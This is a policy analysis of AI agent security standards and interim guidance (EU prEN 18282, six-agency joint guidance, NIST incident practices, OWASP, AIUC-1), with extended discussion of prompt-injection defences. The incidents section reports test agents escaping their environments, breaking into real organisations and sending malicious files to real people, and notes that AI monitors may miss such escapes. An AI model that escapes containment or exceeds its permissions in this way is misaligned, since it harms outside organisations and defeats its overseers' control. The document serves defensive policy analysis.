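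The European project still drew on the slow international one, since prEN 18282 takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. With shared definitions, a company that sells in many countries doesn't have to reconcile several vocabularies. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a separate post by the practitioner, attributes ISO's slow pace to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something generally acceptable.

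### Where the time went

About sixteen months passed between the Commission's first request and the start of the cybersecurity project. The committee then spent nineteen months producing a draft, and the enquiry was due to last two months. Voting has therefore taken up little of the time so far.

The initial wait was partly due to the AI Act itself, which the EU did not adopt until June 2024. For most of that period, nobody knew the exact wording the standard had to support. The nineteen months of drafting are harder to divide among causes, because arguments among members, checks against the law, shortages of expert time and difficult technical questions overlapped. Meanwhile, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers published four versions of it.

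The quality management standard was also late, and immature security techniques can't explain that delay. The standard sets out how a provider should organise its work, which doesn't depend on a solution to prompt injection. Immature techniques may explain part of the six-month gap between its enquiry and the later cybersecurity enquiry, although the committee may simply have started the cybersecurity work later.

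Staffing is a plausible cause of the delay, but the evidence is thin. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's programme took two decisions to support JTC 21's work on harmonised standards. One dealt with proposals for additional standards, which suggests that those proposals were competing with the harmonised standards for the same people's time.

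Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in early 2026. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. One came from the cybersecurity unit and was among the two less active observers. Observers can explain the law and warn of problems, but they can't vote and don't draft the text.

Legal review slows drafting throughout the process. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. The Commission argues that finding legal problems early prevents rejections at the end, which were common when it relied on outside consultants. If so, review may shorten the process as a whole.

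To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let a standard skip the formal vote if its enquiry is positive (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee will then deal with members' comments in the next version. If a national member pointed out that the clause on generative AI was too weak to protect agents, the published standard could still contain that clause until its first revision.

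Procedure explains much of the delay in the AI Act's standards, but far less of why they contain so little on agents. ETSI finished quickly, yet its provisions don't mention agents. A faster JTC 21 would have had the same problem with prompt injection in 2025, when researchers were repeatedly breaking published defences. But it could have reached its first revision sooner, and might have paid more attention to agents then.

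### Who takes part

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21. According to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, 55% of them represented companies or consultancies. Another 23 (16%) came from academia, and 13 (9%) represented civil society. High fees and the practical demands of taking part make it harder for smaller organisations to join.

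These figures don't show whether the committee includes people who research agent security. Corporate members may well have the right expertise, since Nasr and colleagues' team included researchers from AI companies, while an academic member may specialise in law or ethics. Checking would require a list of names and affiliations. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested one, the Commission replied in August 2025 that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

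Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In April 2026, Anjinho wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important issues remained, including the lack of public access to the committee's agendas and minutes. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency.

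Secrecy also makes it harder to improve the standards. A researcher who has found a way past a common defence can't easily learn which working group to tell, or whether that group has already considered and rejected the point.

### What slow consensus buys

The strongest justification for the slow process is the legal force of the finished standard. Once the Commission cites prEN 18282, regulators across the EU will have to presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers. If the clause on generative AI were too weak, the recruitment assistant's provider could satisfy it, leave the assistant open to hidden instructions in CVs and still be presumed compliant. A mistake in voluntary guidance does less damage, because no authority has to accept following the guidance as proof of compliance.

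Consensus also gives companies a single text. CEN and CENELEC's members in 34 countries have to adopt a European standard without changes, so a provider wouldn't need a different design for each market. An objection from a French or Danish expert takes time to resolve during drafting, but resolving it after companies had built products to the standard would be far more expensive. If a cited standard proves inadequate, national governments or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

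The argument from legitimacy is less convincing. The Commission describes standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus, while the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting. But people outside the committee can't read its minutes or see who objected to what, so they have to trust that the members reached a fair agreement. Skipping the formal vote weakens the argument further, because members lose their last chance to reject the text over comments the committee hasn't addressed.

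## Official guidance and private certification issued ahead of standards

Companies that buy agents before NIST or the European committees finish their work still have to decide how to secure them. Government agencies, volunteers and private certifiers have written documents to guide these companies in the meantime. Most of these documents appeared within months and, unlike ETSI's standard, deal with agents directly. But they are much weaker on how an assessor can tell whether a company has followed their recommendations.

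### Joint guidance from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the US, and one cybersecurity agency each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026. The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, all voluntary, for the people who design, develop, deploy and operate agents.

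The agencies say that gaps in security tools for agents and "the immaturity of relevant standards" amplify the other risks. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents will behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency.

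The agencies give an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permissions. A company could restrict the assistant to its user's mailbox, but this advice, taken literally, would still rule it out, because a mailbox full of contracts is sensitive. In practice the company could still justify using it, because the agencies leave each organisation to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and set no threshold for low risk. They also acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and several of their practices concern high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect many readers to go beyond the limit they recommend.

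### Three practices as possible controls

One practice in the guidance is to structure the agent's input with "a clear instruction hierarchy". An assessor could read the developer's instructions to the email assistant and confirm that they rank the user's request above anything in an email, but the model may not follow that ranking. Checking whether it does requires testing the assistant with attacks, and the guidance does not define a passing result for those tests.

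The agencies also recommend "prompt injection filters and semantic analysis to detect malicious instructions", though they describe input controls as a partial mitigation. An assessor can check that a filter is running. But a filter that caught one attack in ten would meet the recommendation just as well as one that caught nine, and adaptive attacks have bypassed most published filters.

Human approval comes closest to a measurable requirement. The agencies say agents should wait for a person's approval before taking high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An assessor could ask the email assistant to delete a client's folder and check whether it waits for approval.

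The company would still decide what counts as high-impact, so it could leave sending contracts off its list. The test also can't detect approval fatigue. A company could measure that by mixing a few made-up harmful requests in with the real ones and counting how many its employees approve, but the guidance doesn't ask for this.

Some narrower practices could become controls with little change. For example, the agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. An assessor can test both, and two laboratories should get the same result. These are ordinary access controls applied to a new kind of program, so they depend very little on research into language models.

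According to Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. This is a sensible test for a manager to apply, but it would fail as a control because nobody fully understands why a language model chooses one action over another. Assessors could reject every agent or accept a short written explanation, depending on how strict they were.

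The measures are missing mainly because agents are hard to evaluate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that results from existing evaluation methods can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and reflect only part of real use. They say these limitations make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Their guidance therefore ends by asking researchers for better benchmarks, shared threat information and wider use of System Theoretic Process Analysis, among other things. This method looks for harm that arises from the interaction of components, even when each one works correctly. It suits teams of agents, but it relies on judgement, so two analysts could list different hazards for the same system.

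### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to *Cyber roundup* (2026), a newsletter from ICAEW, a British accountants' institute. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies have reported that their models left test environments over the summer and broke into real organisations. The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in which an agent sent malicious files to real people during a safety test, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

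The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded on 20 August with a blog post. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre called the post interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The centre told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, to give each agent its own identity, and to name the people responsible for running it. The Australian Signals Directorate has also issued guidance on the software around the model (*ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*).

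The British post came out two weeks after Human Resources Director reported on the institute's incident, faster than any standards body could have responded. But a company that rewrote its procedures around the post in August will have to compare them with the formal guidance when it is published, and later with any standard.

### The October practices

The American response took longer and was more detailed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) came out on 16 October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. By then NIST had been working on its overlays for more than a year without publishing even an outline of the agent controls.

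Part of the explanation is that the three agencies could build on earlier work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, before the break-ins, with more than 400 participants. NIST's report on the workshop came out in November, after the practices. The practices also refer throughout to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to incident response. Because all ten practices are voluntary, the agencies did not need a committee's vote or a test for each one.

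The ten practices follow an incident through five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The last stage asks companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but none of these steps is a legal duty. The agencies also ask companies to prepare for reporting by defining how severe an incident is and opening a channel for reports from outsiders. However, they list severity scores among the areas for future work. In the meantime, each company will have to invent its own scale, so two companies could rate similar incidents differently.

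The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its press release four days later, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged a far larger group, "all organizations utilizing SI", to adopt the practices. A company that makes an email assistant might reasonably ignore them after reading the document, but start implementing them after reading the press release.

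The two texts also define an incident differently. The document defines a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not it affects anyone outside. The press release defines it as a significant action that the user did not intend and that has "real-world impacts".

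| Event | Document's definition | Press release's definition |
|---|---|---|
| An email assistant breaks its operator's rules and deletes a client's folder unasked | Incident | Incident |
| A stranger's email gets the assistant to send out a contract | Not an incident, because an attacker instructed it | Incident |
| An agent under test enters a forbidden internal system and changes nothing | Incident, if significant | Probably not an incident |

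The second row matters most for defences against prompt injection. A company following the October document would not record a successful injection as a control incident, though the injection may still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which NIST defines separately. Companies could therefore report under the practices for years without adding much to what is known about filters or CaMeL.

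The document has one useful category that the press release leaves out, the near-miss. This is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. Near-misses are probably more common than incidents and less embarrassing to report, so they could reveal weak safeguards sooner.

In December, Parnes (2026) criticised the practices in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". One practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and the reporting channel is partly for those parties, but the practices are for the companies that run the agents. If an agent under test broke into an accountancy firm's server, the firm would have to notice by itself or wait for the developer to call, and the document does not give the firm a right to that call.

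Another dispute concerns who should check the developers. The agencies recommend working with independent external auditors, but no standard defines what an auditor of agents must be able to do. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI already depend too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to preserve evidence and trace an intruder, but research groups are more likely to know how to interpret a model's behaviour.

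### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks to web applications. Volunteers, many of whom work for security vendors and technology companies, write the foundation's documents. In December 2025 it published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, labelled the 2026 edition. The first entry is agent goal hijack, which includes prompt injection, and others cover misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory and rogue agents.

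The OWASP list is a good guide to what could go wrong with the email assistant, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include it in their further reading. But it ranks risks and doesn't set requirements. OWASP does not certify products against the list, and a supplier that claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" may have a strong defence against each risk or may only describe each one in its manual.

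OWASP has no fixed schedule for revisions. Recent editions of its web list came out four years apart, while its first list for language model applications, from 2023, was replaced by the end of 2024. By August 2026 it had also introduced a maturity framework for agent security, according to a headline that Mascellino links to. Such a framework typically lets a company rate its own progress, which helps with planning but gives customers only weak evidence of its security.

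OWASP's earlier work on websites is the best example of how such lists can feed into binding rules. Shops that accept cards are bound by contract to follow the payment card industry's security standard, and early versions of that standard referred to OWASP's guidelines. The 2008 version listed ten kinds of vulnerability from OWASP's guide and required companies to use the newer list if OWASP updated it. The card companies could therefore keep their requirement the same while volunteers kept the list current. OWASP also wrote a separate Application Security Verification Standard, whose requirements a tester can check one by one.

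Agent security could follow the same route, but web programmers already had reliable techniques, such as parameterised queries, for several of the attacks on their list. There is no equally reliable technique for the first entry on the list for agents.

### AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents

AIUC-1 goes further than guidance because companies can be audited against it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, wrote it with outside advisers. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents. AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It is an industry specification because one company controls the text, although AIUC calls it a standard.

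AIUC revises the specification every quarter. An independent auditor checks the applicant's policies and technical safeguards, and testers attack the product. A certificate lasts a year, but the product needs further tests each quarter to keep it. Quarterly testing suits agents better than a single annual audit. If the email assistant's developer switched to a weaker model in April, the July tests might reveal the change, although customers would have had the weaker model for three months.

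A certificate for the email assistant would show that certain safeguards existed at the time of the audit and that the product met the scheme's requirements in a particular set of attacks. It would not show how the assistant would fare against a more skilled attacker or one who made ten times as many attempts. Quarterly revisions also make certificates harder to compare, because two suppliers could hold valid certificates based on versions of the scheme nearly a year apart. A customer would need to know what had changed between those versions.

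An insurer that pays when a certified agent causes a loss has a reason to want strict certification requirements. But a certifier has a conflict of interest because it earns more when more companies pass, and a rival could attract applicants with an easier scheme. Which incentive is stronger depends on who bears the losses, so customers have reason to find out whether the certifier or a separate insurer would pay.

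Insurance could also produce some of the deployment evidence that standards committees lack. To be paid, a company must report its loss, and the insurer will want to know which safeguards were running at the time. Over several years, claims could show whether assistants that ask for approval lose fewer files than those that rely on a filter. However, the insurer would have a commercial reason to keep this data private, and small losses would never become claims.

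### Whether early documents help or delay standards

Guidance has become a standard before. ETSI's baseline grew out of a voluntary British code and earlier guidelines from government agencies. NIST could take a similar path, since its November bulletin lists an update of its incident response guide, SP 800-61, among future work. NIST's main catalogue already has a control, IR-6, that requires staff to report suspected incidents within a period the organisation chooses, so an overlay for agents could set that period in hours.

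These documents could instead make a standard seem less urgent. A legislator who sees ten official practices may conclude that the government has dealt with the problem, and a buyer who receives a certificate may stop asking for anything else. A developer can also choose the document that is easiest to satisfy and advertise that one. All of this work may also need the same few experts. The October practices can't explain why NIST's overlays were late, however, because the overlays had been in preparation for eleven months before the first break-in.

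Nobody has measured which effect is larger for agents, and the answer probably differs by provision. A committee could adopt the rule about deletion of logs with little extra work, and the agencies' definition of a near-miss gives it a usable starting point. The phrase "a clear instruction hierarchy" doesn't advance the committee's work, however many agencies repeat it. Private certification seems more likely than government advice to reduce the pressure for formal standards, because it gives buyers something that looks like a finished standard, while the six agencies repeatedly tell readers that standards are immature.

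Guidance may also acquire legal force without the scrutiny a standard receives. If courts treat a voluntary NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, as Wallsten and Oh Lam expect, they could use guidance where no standard exists. A company whose email assistant leaked a contract might have to explain why it ignored advice from six agencies in five countries to keep AI agents away from sensitive tasks. The agencies wrote that advice as a precaution, and a standards committee would probably have required them to define it more precisely.

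### Incidents as evidence

The break-ins partly answer the complaint that nobody has evidence from outside the laboratory. They establish that agents can harm real organisations without an attacker's involvement, so a committee no longer has to take that risk on trust. They provide much less evidence about mitigations, because most of the break-ins happened while companies were testing the hacking abilities of their most capable models, under conditions very different from an office where an assistant sorts email.

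According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* for August, the UK AI Security Institute found that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in an incident during its own test. The institute also considered people's vigilance more important than technical barriers against more capable agents. This is evidence for human approval from a case where people had a real chance to stop an agent. But it is a single case, and it doesn't show how well employees would do after months of routine requests.

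Voluntary disclosure also gives an unreliable count of incidents. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, reports that both companies admitted in September that incidents had gone further than they first disclosed. Johnson writes that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. Incidents those systems miss probably go unreported.

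An unreliable count can make a worse mitigation look better. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 customers for their email assistants. The first asks users to approve every transfer and reports ten leaked files, while the second relies on a filter and reports two. A committee that saw only these reports would choose the filter, which seems five times as effective. But if the first company finds and reports half of its leaks and the second only one in twenty, the true numbers are 20 and 40, so half as many files leaked with approval as with the filter.

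Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, but it has been slow to arrive even for conventional attacks. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. The rule under it will give critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed the statutory deadline for the rule, was delayed further by a shutdown of its parent department, and then missed its September target. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, but that CISA had expanded its incident form to record attackers' techniques in more detail.

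The rule would capture only some of the evidence about agents. If a developer's agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report the break-in but might not know that an agent was responsible. The developer would know much more about the model, its permissions and its safeguards, but would not have to report the break-in unless it was itself a critical infrastructure company.

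*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie incident reporting to public policy purposes. For a standards committee, the purpose would be to learn which mitigations work. Each report would have to record which mitigations were in place, what the agent had permission to do, and whether anyone approved the action. Even complete reports would cover only failures, so to judge a filter or an approval rule, the committee would also need to know how many ordinary tasks agents completed safely and how many legitimate emails and transfers the safeguards blocked.
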